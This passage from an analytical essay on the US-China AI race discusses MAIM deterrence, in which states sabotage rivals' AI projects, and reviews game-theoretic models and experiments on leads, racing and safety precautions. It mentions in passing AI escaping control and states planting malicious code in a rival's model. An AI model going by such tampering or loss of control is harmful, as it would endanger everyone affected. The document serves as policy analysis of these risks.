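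This protection does not cover everything states fight over. Better targeting could help a state seize territory that its nuclear-armed rival considers less than vital, and Fearon accepts that it could help China in the early stages of an attack on Taiwan. AGI might also make existing arsenals less secure until the threatened state built more weapons or changed how it controlled them, and both responses carry dangers. Fearon thinks a premeditated first strike is unlikely. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A war that began this way would be pre-emptive rather than preventive.

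Leaders also have to believe Fearon's argument for it to restrain them. In another chapter, Karl Mueller of RAND argues that beliefs about AGI matter more for stability than what AGI can do. Even if a disarming strike were impossible, a state could still attack because it thought its rival would soon be able to carry one out. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that such a state may feel it has to strike first.

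Mueller also argues that a wide lead might not alarm China at all. Beijing could let the Americans do the expensive early research, then copy what works and put it to better use. An attack would cut off the research China was copying, so spying would serve it much better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company.

The contributors also disagree about pace. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period before AGI in which neither side knows what the other has. Her remedy is a faster and more open race, which would shorten that period. But the commitment problem makes a slow shift in power look safer. Both can be true, since a slow shift gives less reason to attack at any one moment but leaves more time for misjudgements. Kreps's remedy also depends on openness, and companies and governments in a fast race have strong reasons to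 hide their progress.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes using the threat of preventive attack to keep the peace. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's AI chief. They describe a system of deterrence they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. If one state tries to dominate the others through superintelligence, its rivals sabotage the project. Because each state expects this, none makes the attempt.

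A state could first spy on its rival's AI projects, then secretly spoil a training run, then launch cyberattacks on the power supply or cooling of a data centre, and bomb the building only if all this failed. Hendrycks and colleagues consider such sabotage fairly easy and think MAIM already describes the situation between the AI powers. Under MAIM, neither side could gain the kind of lead that Anthropic wants, because its rival would sabotage its projects.

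Delaney splits the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each one is:

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70%).
2. If so, China will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60%).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The inputs are one analyst's guesses, and the claims are not independent, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the Americans to hit back hard. The six-month threshold is demanding because it is about as long as the whole American lead that scaling01 measured in July 2026, so a campaign that met it could wipe out that lead.

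For MAIM to work, each side must see what the other is building. Delaney expects China to follow American progress closely, because it has good spies and American companies have weak security. But China could watch the decisive project and miss its importance, because influential people there are more doubtful than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. China might also notice too late if AI improved itself extremely quickly. If AI improved slowly, the United States might never gain a decisive advantage, and there would be nothing worth sabotaging. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months or years would probably leave China enough time.

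The protection against theft that Amodei wants would make American progress harder for rivals to see. Delaney points out that supporters of MAIM should not want the strongest protection, because a rival can't watch or quietly sabotage a laboratory that its spies can't enter. The rival might then have to choose between doing nothing and sending missiles. But spies who can watch a project can usually steal from it, so leaving laboratories open to them would shrink the American lead.

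Inspections might let rivals see each other's AI progress without stealing information. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI could help carry out inspections without exposing secrets. Brundage proposes accounting for how large stocks of advanced chips are used, so that little computing power remains unexplained. However, arms control agreements that relied on verification took years to prepare, and the two governments have barely begun.

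MAIM also requires each side to be capable of doing real damage. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, of RAND, doubts that either is. He thinks neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney is less sure, because the most advanced computing is still concentrated in a few places. Data centres are vulnerable to missiles, and according to TechRadar, Iranian strikes on Amazon's data centres knocked some American military capabilities offline. But those were a few buildings within Iran's range. The United States could put its next data centres underground or spread a training run over many sites, and each threat of sabotage gives it more reason to do so.

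Sabotage can work without destroying anything. China could insert malicious code into an American model, or merely claim that it had, and make the Americans afraid to trust the model with military work. That might remove much of the American advantage without provoking a war.

Finally, both sides need to know what would trigger an attack. An AI project becomes dangerous gradually, with no event as unmistakable as a nuclear explosion. The United States could enlarge its training runs a little at a time and never give China an obvious moment to act. Delaney accepts this difficulty but doesn't think it defeats the proposal. Russia doesn't know exactly which aircraft or drones NATO would shoot down, and that uncertainty makes it more careful. Early, minor sabotage could also show the Americans what China would not tolerate.

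Mazarr thinks this uncertainty would make MAIM dangerous. Each government would study the other's laboratories with near-paranoid attention and might start a war over a misread report. A state close to superintelligence might also rush to finish, because it could then block the attack. Such a race would produce the rushed decisions that deterrence is meant to prevent. Mazarr adds that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War by making a first strike official policy. Nuclear deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, since the other would still be able to retaliate.

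This objection is weaker against spoiling training runs than against bombing, as states already launch cyberattacks on each other without going to war. But minor sabotage probably wouldn't delay a determined leader for long, and major sabotage would risk war. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, analysed the choice as a series of games and found that rivals could settle into sabotaging each other even though both would do better by cooperating. Cooperation became more feasible when Root added dangers to both sides, such as AI that escapes control.

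### Making an attack pointless

Mazarr would rather keep the rivals roughly level without the threats. Under an alternative called Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would also improve their intelligence about those projects and keep investing so that neither falls decisively behind. Above all, they would make their data centres and societies harder to damage. Mazarr concedes that the promises would mean little by themselves. The plan relies on each side being able to survive an attack and retaliate.

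Mueller sorts ways to prevent an attack into protection, threats of punishment, and reassurance. Protection is expensive, and an attacker can look for unprotected targets. Some attacks on AI are also so cheap that even a small chance of success would justify them. Punishment depends on knowing whom to punish, and a government may never learn who corrupted a training run. Reassurance could include openness or a share in the technology, so that the rival has something to lose by attacking.

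*The AGI Rideout Strategy* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) likewise recommends resilience over trying to win the race or slow it down. This advice conflicts directly with MAIM, because dispersed, well-defended data centres would make a preventive attack less attractive but would also let a leader pull ahead without fear of sabotage.

Mazarr can accept that because he expects superintelligence to arrive in many small steps, and earlier in some fields than in others, so no single step would leave the trailing state defenseless against the leader. In terms of the two-period example, he assumes that power will shift slowly. AI research accelerated in 2026, which makes that assumption riskier, at least for uses that need only software.

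### Whether near-equals should race

The case for racing to build superintelligence may defeat itself. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* recounts that in 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress made its top recommendation a programme to build AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project that built the first atomic bomb. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman call the self-defeating logic of such a race the Manhattan Trap. A government races because it thinks superintelligence would give the winner a decisive advantage, and winning is worth far less if it would not. But if it would, rivals have good reason to attack before that government wins, and the AI it is building is powerful enough to be catastrophic if it escapes control.

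Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma, in which each would hold back if it were confident that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each does best by racing whatever the other does. Their conclusion depends on how governments weigh the dangers, because leaders who fear a rival's victory more than a disaster with their own AI will see a prisoner's dilemma and race.

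In *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race*, published in the online journal Lawfare, Goldstein and Salib (2025) argue that the best time to stop a race is when it is close. They imagine a ten-mile race in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser gets a bullet in the head. A runner with a head start of nine and a half miles might sensibly run, but two runners at the starting line would do better to call the race off.

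Put as a formula, a race is worth

$$pW - (1-p)L,$$

where *p* is the chance of winning, *W* the value of winning and *L* the harm from losing. Calling it off is worth zero. If losing is ten times as bad as winning is good, racing makes sense only for a runner whose chance of winning exceeds 10/11, or about 91%. At even odds it is a terrible bet.

Goldstein and Salib anticipate the objection that AI has no finish line and that the rewards grow faster than the lead. For example, AI that is 5% better might bring an extra 5% of world output, while AI that is 10% better might bring 20%. They reply that extra effort gains rivals least when they are nearly level. They propose a joint laboratory at the frontier, with American and Chinese chief executives, shared control and equal shares of the tax revenue.

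The reply works only for a government that looks just one step ahead. On their numbers, the second 5% is worth 15 points of output, and nobody can reach it without first gaining the initial 5%. A government that plans further ahead would therefore place a high value on a small early lead.

The argument also assumes that the runners can call off the race. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that if winning and losing were the only outcomes, the runners at the starting line should run as fast as they could. Either side could also win by cheating on a truce between equals, which is the weakness Aschenbrenner saw in any treaty made during a close race. Goldstein and Salib point out that the biggest AI projects are hard to hide, and that the New START treaty let the United States and Russia check each other's nuclear forces. But those checks broke down after Russia invaded Ukraine.

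Goldstein and Salib's argument also poses a problem for Anthropic, because it implies that a country with a long lead should keep racing. A wide lead would then give the United States *less* reason to slow down. Goldstein and Salib wrote in March 2025, just after DeepSeek had startled Washington, and even then they doubted that China had caught up. A lead of about half a year is too small to make victory safe, but perhaps large enough to persuade a president that the United States is far enough ahead to keep racing.

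## Mathematical models of a race between a leader and a trailing rival

The runners in Goldstein and Salib's ten-mile race can only run or stay home. AI developers can also choose how careful to be, and one that fears losing may accept more danger to go faster. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this choice, and many later researchers have built on its model.

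Each team in the model has a capability, meaning its skill at building AI, and chooses a safety level from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins by building the first very powerful AI. That AI works as intended with a probability equal to the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

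A safe win is worth 1 to a team and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's safe victory is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1.

### How the lead limits the leader's safety

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by *L*. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the trailing team can accept defeat. That is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to it, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Alternatively, it can cut its own safety to just below *s* − *L*, which gives it the higher score and a payoff of about *s* − *L*. It prefers to overtake when

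$$s - L > s(1-e), \quad \text{that is, when} \quad s > L/e.$$

A leader more careful than *L*/*e* would therefore lose the race, and a less careful one would be taking a needless risk. The leader chooses

$$s = \min(L/e,\; 1).$$

When enmity (*e*) is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a safety level of 0.2 and so an 80% risk of disaster. A lead of 0.6 lowers the risk to 40%. When enmity is 0.5, a lead of 0.2 allows a safety level of 0.4, which lowers the risk to 60%, and a lead of 0.5 removes the risk.

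When *e* = 1, the trailing team drops every precaution and still loses. It does no direct harm, because only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. The danger is that the leader has to cut its own precautions to stay in front.

The lead in this formula is relative to how much a team would gain by skipping all its precautions. Suppose skipping them would save 12 months. With *e* = 1, a 12-month lead would be just enough for complete safety, and a six-month lead would leave a 50% risk. If skipping them would save 24 months, even a 12-month lead would leave a 50% risk. Anthropic's target of 12 to 24 months would be easier to judge if it came with an estimate of how much time skipping precautions would save.

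### Knowing the size of the lead

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know their own capability but not their rivals'. With two teams, one whose capability is *x* chooses a safety level of *x*/(1 + *e*), up to a maximum of 1. The true size of the lead doesn't affect this choice. If *e* = 1, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.5 whether its rival's capability is 0.9 or 0.1.

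A race can be safer when the teams don't know each other's capabilities. Suppose two teams have an enmity of *e* = 1, and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2. By Armstrong and colleagues' formulas, the average risk of disaster is 42% if both capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows even its own. The leader cuts corners whenever its rival is close if capabilities are public. When they are private, only a weak team cuts corners, so the winner can be reckless only if both teams are weak. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little compared with risk-taking.

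Adding teams usually increases the risk, because the second-best team tends to be closer to the best. With five teams instead of two, the three risks in the example become 67%, 67% and 60%. The exception is a race with private information in which skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams take risks there and the best of many teams is seldom weak.

In this model, the lead that matters is over the nearest rival of any nationality, so closely matched American companies would still have reason to rush even with a national lead. There is presumably less enmity between two American companies than between Washington and Beijing, so a narrow gap between the companies should do less damage.

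### Adding luck

The higher score always wins in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but research involves luck. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the lower score win sometimes. If the leader's score is higher by *d*, its chance of winning is

$$\frac{1}{1+\exp(-md)},$$

where *m* is how decisive a small advantage is. An advantage of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning when *m* = 1 and a 77% chance when *m* = 6. As *m* grows without limit, the result approaches Armstrong and colleagues' formula.

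More decisive races are usually more dangerous, since cutting precautions is more likely to change who wins. How decisive the race is also affects whether openness is safer than secrecy. Rivals that can see each other's capabilities may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and drop their precautions. In a very decisive race, the danger from close rivals outweighs the benefit of reduced competition between distant ones, so secrecy is safer, while openness is safer in a less decisive race. In the main numerical example, the switch came at *m* = 6.

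Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate decisiveness with the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and scientists in rival countries were still publishing important results. By 1942, the United States could forecast fairly accurately how long a bomb would take. It greatly increased spending and later went ahead with the first test, although some of its physicists still worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. This fits the model, but the United States had also entered the war, which would explain the haste just as well.

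### Race or pause

Governments may not be able to adjust safety as finely as these teams do. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) model two states that can only race or pause. A state that races has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI if it wins. A state that pauses runs no such risk and can still win, because the pause is temporary, but the delay sets it back by 0.15 units of capability.

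The states' choices depend on the capability gap and on how bad a disaster would be relative to a safe win, which is worth 1. The table shows the results of Roussel and colleagues' formulas for a race in which the loser gets nothing and luck plays a small part.

| Capability gap | Disaster costs 1 | Disaster costs 2 | Disaster costs 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | both race | both race or both pause | both race or both pause |
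| 0.1 | both race | both race | both pause |
| 0.2 | both race | leader pauses, trailing state races | both pause |
| 0.3 | leader pauses, trailing state races | leader pauses, trailing state races | both pause |

If a disaster does little harm, nearly equal rivals both race, while a wide gap lets the leader pause as the trailing state keeps racing. Suppose a disaster causes a loss of 2 and the gap is 0.2. The trailing state raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38% by racing while the leader pauses. The leader still prefers to pause because it has a 62% chance of winning safely. The chance of disaster is about 6% (38% of 15%), compared with 15% if both raced.

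The middle column also shows that a small gap can be worse than none. If two equal states both pause, each has an even chance of winning, which is enough for either to keep pausing if it trusts the other. A state that is 0.1 behind has only a 27% chance if both pause, so it would race even if the leader paused. The leader expects this, so it races too.

When the loss from a disaster is 5, equality is less reliable than a lead of 0.1 at preventing a race. Equal states might still race because each fears that the other will. With a lead of 0.1, the leader pauses whatever its rival does, and the trailing state then does best to pause too.

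Roussel and colleagues find that pausing is easier when the prize for winning is smaller and when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. AI's rapid progress in 2026 has probably reduced that doubt. In their model, each state decides only once and both know the size of the gap between them, so the model can't show what happens as the gap changes.

### Whether fear of disaster slows anyone down

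Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that warnings about how large an AI disaster could be won't help persuade states to pause once a race is under way. Tan's model has two equal players who both suffer any disaster, whoever causes it.

Suppose AI is worth 10 to whoever deploys it first and nothing to the other player, deployment costs 1, and there is a 20% chance of a disaster that costs each player 100. Deploying first is worth

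$$0.8 \times 10 - 0.2 \times 100 - 1 = -13.$$

Letting the rival deploy is worth −20, because the rival's AI is just as likely to cause the disaster. Deploying is better by 7. If the disaster caused a loss of 1,000 instead, deploying would be worth −193 and letting the rival deploy −200, so the difference would still be 7. Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions in which players deploy despite expecting a loss. This region grows as the disaster gets worse.

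Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon at RAND reached a more hopeful result. Their model, as Tan summarises it, starts with a prisoner's dilemma between two states that have not yet begun to race. Mutual restraint becomes stable when the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first.

The two models differ in what happens when one side waits. In Tan's model, the rival deploys an equally dangerous AI at once, so waiting prevents nothing. In Roussel and colleagues' model, a state that pauses might still win and deploy a safer AI, so it has a reason to care how bad a disaster would be. A state with a lead is more likely to win despite pausing and deploy that safer AI, whereas two states that are level and weeks from finishing are closer to Tan's case.

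Tan also shows how concern about safety can speed up a race. If a state thinks its own AI has a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 70%, it has an extra reason to deploy first. With the loss from a disaster set at 100, deploying before its rival lowers the state's expected loss from 30 to 10. People who share Amodei's worry about reckless Chinese projects could feel this pressure strongly.

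### Slowing down while the rival catches up

In practice, rivals can watch each other and change speed. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two firms that do this, and think the results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm can develop AI at any speed from 0 to 1. The safety level, meaning the most advanced AI that safety research can handle, rises at a constant speed *g*, which is less than 1. Development is safe while the more advanced firm stays at or below that level. Above it, a disaster that would end both firms' profits can strike at any time.

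A firm's profits grow at a rate of *α* for each unit of its own speed and shrink at a rate of *β* for each unit of its rival's. If both firms race at full speed instead of keeping to the safety level, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down alone loses more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because its rival doesn't slow down with it. The outcome depends on how the disaster rate compares with these two numbers:

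- If the rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), level firms can't sustain restraint, and racing is stable.
- If it is between the two, racing and restraint are both stable.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, restraint is stable and racing is not.

Equals can restrain each other if the danger is great enough. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh use an example with a rate of 0.9, where both outcomes are possible. The leader is 0.1 ahead and exactly at the safety level. If the leader slows down, the trailing firm can safely run at full speed until it catches up.

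Racing is worth 0.345 to the leader, in units of its current profit. Slowing down is worth about 0.370 if the trailing firm will also slow down once it has caught up, and 0.340 if it will keep racing. The leader's choice therefore depends on its guess about the rival's later behaviour, so knowing the exact size of the lead and of the danger isn't enough to predict whether the firms will race.

A larger lead can make the leader less willing to slow down. If the disaster rate is a constant 0.9 whenever the leader is above the safety level, then at a lead of 0.4, slowing down is worth only 0.339 even if the rival can be trusted, so the leader races. The leader switches from slowing down to racing once its lead reaches just under 0.3. In this model, a lead earns extra profit while the firm keeps it, so a firm that is further ahead has more to lose by letting its rival catch up. This assumption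 fits a company with customers better than a government that wants security, but a government that valued dominance for its own sake would also be tempted to keep racing.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. If a firm sees its rival's work only after a delay, the rival can speed up in secret and keep the lead it builds. With the same numbers, restraint between equals lasts only if the delay is no longer than about 0.6 units of time, which is long enough for a firm that cheats to get 0.3 ahead. If the disaster rate is above the upper boundary, restraint can last whatever the delay. Fudenberg and Koh suggest letting outside evaluators such as METR track work inside the companies, which is also the first step in Amodei's plan.

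### Sharing findings instead of scores

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models what would happen if competing labs immediately published every finding about AI capabilities, so that rivals had their methods and didn't just see their progress. No lab could then get ahead, so none would gain an advantage by hurrying. Each lab's research would also advance all the others, so each would bear the full danger that its own research added.

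Gan starts from the AI Futures Project's hypothetical 18-month final stretch with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Three labs share the danger and compete for a commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two tied rivals has a 55% chance of winning the prize, compared with one in three if all three are tied. A common rule that served the labs' joint interests would lengthen the stretch to 69 months and cut the risk to 6%. With complete and immediate sharing, the labs would choose that slower pace on their own.

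If only one lab adopts the slow pace, its rivals cut the share of computing power they use for research from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls only to 57%. Gan therefore doesn't expect the White House Accord of September 2026, which sets no limit on speed, to slow the race.

Armstrong and colleagues find that information about rivals increases the danger, while Gan finds that sharing removes much of it. These results are compatible because sharing all methods eliminates the lead that teams compete for, while learning a rival's score does not. But Gan's result is hard to apply to states. The model covers labs in one country, and Gan warns that published findings would also reach foreign rivals. Real releases also come late and leave things out, which restores part of the incentive to hurry. If the United States published everything and China did not, China could combine American findings with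 its own secret ones and might pull ahead.

### Giving up or gambling

Economists have two opposite predictions about a competitor that has fallen well behind. In one group of models, including Christopher Harris and John Vickers's 1980s models of patent races, the competitor becomes discouraged. Extra effort costs money and is unlikely to change the result, so the trailing firm eases off, and the leader can relax too.

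Another prediction is that the trailing state gambles. Suppose it is three steps behind with one move left, and the leader has stopped to test its system. A safe programme would gain one step for certain, and the state would still lose. A risky programme has a one-in-four chance of gaining four steps and otherwise gains nothing. Both programmes gain one step on average, but only the risky one gives the state a chance of winning. The leader prefers the safe option because it wins if nothing surprising happens. Luís Cabral and other economists have studied contests in which competitors choose how much risk to take.

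A gamble with AI might also cause a disaster that hurts the gambler. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) include this possibility. Winning is worth 0 to a state, losing is worth −*e* and a disaster is worth −1. Consider a trailing state with one last chance to deploy what it has. If it gives up, it gets −*e*. If it deploys, it wins with probability *p*, causes a disaster with probability *d* and otherwise loses. Gambling is then better when

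$$e > \frac{d}{p+d}.$$

With a 10% chance of disaster and a 25% chance of winning, the state gambles when enmity exceeds about 0.29. If its chance of winning is only 2%, enmity has to exceed about 0.83. A state is therefore likely to give up if it is hopelessly behind, but may gamble if it has a real chance of winning.

In the full model, the states gain knowledge at random intervals and can wait until they understand the technology better. When enmity is high and the trailing state's technology is already good enough to win, the race becomes safer if that state catches up, because it can then deploy an equally powerful system that it understands better. In one of Stafford and colleagues' examples, catching up cuts the chance that such a deployment causes disaster from 11% to 1%. When enmity is moderate, or the trailing state has little chance of winning, that state waits, and catching up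 makes the race more dangerous.

A leader that expects a desperate rival to deploy something dangerous may also take more risks to finish first.

China is about half a year behind and has strong models of its own, so it looks more like a capable trailing state than a hopeless one. If its leaders thought that losing to the United States would be nearly as bad as a catastrophe, a somewhat wider American lead might provoke them to gamble, while a much wider one might persuade them to give up. Helping the trailing state catch up could also reduce the danger in this model, but Stafford and colleagues warn against treating this as general advice. They think that reducing enmity, which never increases the danger in their model, may be more effective.

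Making the technology a little safer can increase the overall risk of disaster. In an example with low enmity, both states deploy the most powerful version they have whenever the chance that doing so causes a disaster is below about 17%. Between 17% and 20% the trailing state can hold back, and above 20% the leader can too. Safety research that cut the chance from 21% to 16% would therefore lead both to deploy. In Gan's model, labs also speed up when safety research becomes more productive, which cancels about a quarter to a third of the benefit. A leader that uses its lead to make AI only slightly safer may get less protection than it expects.

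### The assumptions behind the results

Armstrong and colleagues' case for a wide lead treats enmity as fixed, but a widening lead could make the trailing state more afraid of losing. Suppose the lead grows from 0.2 to 0.4, and enmity rises from 0.4 to 0.8 as a result. The leader's safety level, which is the lead divided by enmity, is 0.5 both before and after the change, so doubling the lead has not increased safety. If enmity rose faster than the lead, the race would become more dangerous. A government seeking a wide lead for safety would therefore need to keep its rival's fear from growing as fast as the lead.

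The same model assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. Emery-Xu and colleagues also try a version in which the loser's precautions matter, as they would if both sides ran dangerous tests. When neither side knows its capability, both take fewer precautions than in the original version, because each controls only part of the danger. A wide lead would give less protection in such a race, because the trailing state could still release an AI that escaped control, however careful the leader was.

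A leader's caution also depends on whether the race has an end. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues, Roussel and colleagues, and Stafford and colleagues, one winner takes the prize, so a leader that is far enough ahead can be careful and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the race never ends, and a firm with a long lead may keep racing to protect its income. If Arbel and Tokson are right that the AI race has no finish line, there is reason to doubt that a leader would slow down merely because it was safe to do so.

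None of these models lets the trailing state bomb a data centre or start a war, so they leave out the commitment problem. They also treat each state as a single player that calculates its chances correctly. In the one-shot version of Stafford and colleagues' model, a trailing state with a 2% chance of winning gives up unless enmity is above 0.83. If its leaders mistakenly believed the chance was 25%, they would gamble at much lower enmity.

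## Experiments and games in which people play rivals in an AI race

The players in a mathematical model calculate their chances and act accordingly, but people may panic, copy each other or misjudge the odds. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers online and paid them to compete in a simulated AI race to see how people behave.

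Each player ran a company competing with one other company for "technological supremacy". In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward one step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 units of play money, worth £2, and tied players split the prize. Players also earned a small amount each round, always more for Unsafe development.

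A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback rose with the player's share of Unsafe choices, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A winner in the 60% group who had played Unsafe half the time had a 30% chance of losing everything.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance. They expected players to be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. They also expected players' taste for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict how often those players chose Unsafe. Both predictions failed. The 60% and 90% groups each chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. A 10% group, added later, chose it 64% of the time.

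The figure for the 90% group is surprisingly high, because two players who always chose Safe could expect 59 units each, compared with about seven if both always chose Unsafe. Competition may have made people reckless, but the experiment had no comparison group that played without a rival.

### What being ahead did

When their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 decisions by 338 players. They concluded that being ahead made people choose Unsafe less often and falling behind made them choose it more often. Exploratory analysis like this is more likely than a test planned in advance to turn up a coincidence.

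The detailed results are also more complicated than that conclusion, because the effect of a lead depended on what both players had done in the previous round. The table shows how each extra step of lead changed the odds of choosing Unsafe, calculated from the fullest version of the analysis.

| Previous round | Coefficient for each step ahead | Change in the odds of Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Both played Safe | −0.296 | −26% |
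| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −0.078 | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +0.170 | +19% |
| Both played Unsafe | +0.205 | +23% |

Being ahead made players clearly less likely to choose Unsafe only when both players had just played Safe. That result is only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.048, against the usual limit of 0.05), and it is not significant (*p* = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out each player's first-round choice. Players chose Unsafe more than half the time, so most decisions did not follow a round in which both had played Safe. In the simpler analysis, which assumes that a lead has the same effect after every kind of round, being ahead made no significant difference, and the estimate was slightly in the direction of more Unsafe play.

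The leaders might look reckless because people who liked playing Unsafe would tend to take the lead and then carry on as before. A player could get ahead only by choosing Unsafe more often than the rival, and each extra Unsafe choice added half a step to the lead. An experimenter could test the effect of the lead itself by randomly choosing which player starts one, two or three steps ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han let the leads arise from play and warn that their results don't isolate cause and effect.

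The rival's last move predicted a player's next choice better than the player's position did. Suppose a player has just played Safe and has a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe next. If the rival had just played Unsafe instead of Safe, that chance would rise to about 65%. Being one step further ahead would lower it to about 43%, but only if the rival had also just played Safe. A lead would have to grow by about two steps to matter as much as the rival's last move, and that takes four rounds of playing Unsafe against a rival who plays Safe.

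Even this result is weaker in the analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han planned in advance, which allows for some pairs being more reckless than others throughout. In that analysis, the estimated effect of the rival's last move is less than half as large, and neither it nor the effect of position is quite statistically significant (*p* = 0.057 and 0.064). Some of what looks like copying may therefore come from pairs in which both players were reckless from the start.

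The paper's title overstates these results. Falling behind in a cautious race may tempt a player to take more risks, but there is better evidence that people respond to a rival's recklessness with their own. If governments behave the same way, the leader's visible conduct could matter more than the size of its lead. If the United States were 18 months ahead and still rushing, China would have little reason to be careful.

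The risk of a setback in this experiment also fell only on the winner. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could even do better by staying just behind a reckless rival and letting the rival take the gamble. But a state that fell behind in AI would not be safe if the leader's AI escaped control. The experiment can't show whether sharing the danger would make people more careful or make them keener to win so that a reckless rival doesn't.

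Players also saw the exact gap after every round, whereas governments have to guess it.

### Prospect theory and the direction of a lead

Prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, offers one reason why people who are losing might take more risks. According to the theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses relative to a reference point, often what they already have. They tend to avoid risk when choosing between gains and to gamble when doing so might save them from a loss.

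In one of Kahneman and Tversky's experiments, 80% of people preferred a certain gain of 3,000 to an 80% chance of gaining 4,000, although the gamble was worth 3,200 on average. When the same sums were losses, 92% preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a certain loss of 3,000, although the gamble's average loss was larger, at 3,200.

Prospect theory predicts more risk-taking by a state that sees itself as losing relative to a reference point, which may be the leader in an AI race rather than the trailing state. Suppose the American lead shrinks from 12 months to six. Officials in Washington who had got used to 12 months would see a loss, while officials in Beijing would see a gain, so the theory would predict more risk-taking by the United States. If the lead grew from six months to 12, it would predict more by China. And if China's leaders had expected to reach parity by now, they might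 see even a steady six-month American lead as a loss.

Applying the theory therefore requires knowing the size of the lead, whether it is growing or shrinking, and what each government had expected.

A trailing competitor may also gamble because it has calculated that the risk is worth taking, as in the models where only a risky programme gives it a chance of winning. This makes prospect theory hard to test in a contest, because a desperate person and a calculating one may make the same choice.

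### Risk-taking among weightlifters

Weightlifting shows risk-taking unusually clearly because lifters announce the weight before each attempt. A heavier lift counts for more if it succeeds but is more likely to fail. Genakos and Pagliero (2012), in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, studied 3,763 athletes at the Olympics and the World and European Championships between 1990 and 2006. They could compare the same athlete's choices at different ranks within one competition.

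Lifters took more risk when they were behind, unless they were far behind. A lifter in sixth place announced a weight at least 1.8 kg heavier than the same lifter would have in first place, which is about half the usual increase between attempts. Below sixth place, the extra risk shrank, and it disappeared after 17th. The biggest differences between neighbouring places were between first and second, and between third and fourth, where the medals stop. This fits the prediction that a trailing competitor gambles if it has a real chance of winning a prize and otherwise gives up.

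The gaps between athletes mattered as well as their rank. Compared with athletes who had close competitors on both sides, athletes announced 1.2 kg more when they were close behind the person ahead and far ahead of the person below, and 1.2 kg less when they were far behind the person ahead and only slightly ahead of the person below. Athletes also took more risk when more than half the field was within 10 kg of them.

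These results are more informative about a trailing state than about a leader. A weightlifter with a rival close behind can protect their place by choosing a lighter weight, but an AI developer in that position would be slowed down by precautions and could lose its place. Wanting to stay in first place could therefore make the developer reckless, even if it makes a lifter cautious.

Genakos and Pagliero also found that, for the same weight, an athlete's chance of success was at least ten percentage points higher in sixth place than in first. They think the pressure of being near the top makes athletes perform worse. Athletes also failed more often when competition was more intense or the event more prestigious. A close AI race might therefore cause mistakes even if nobody decides to take more risk. Unlike a lifter on the platform, governments have advisers and time to deliberate, but exhausted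 people in a crisis can still make bad decisions.

### Games with officials and experts

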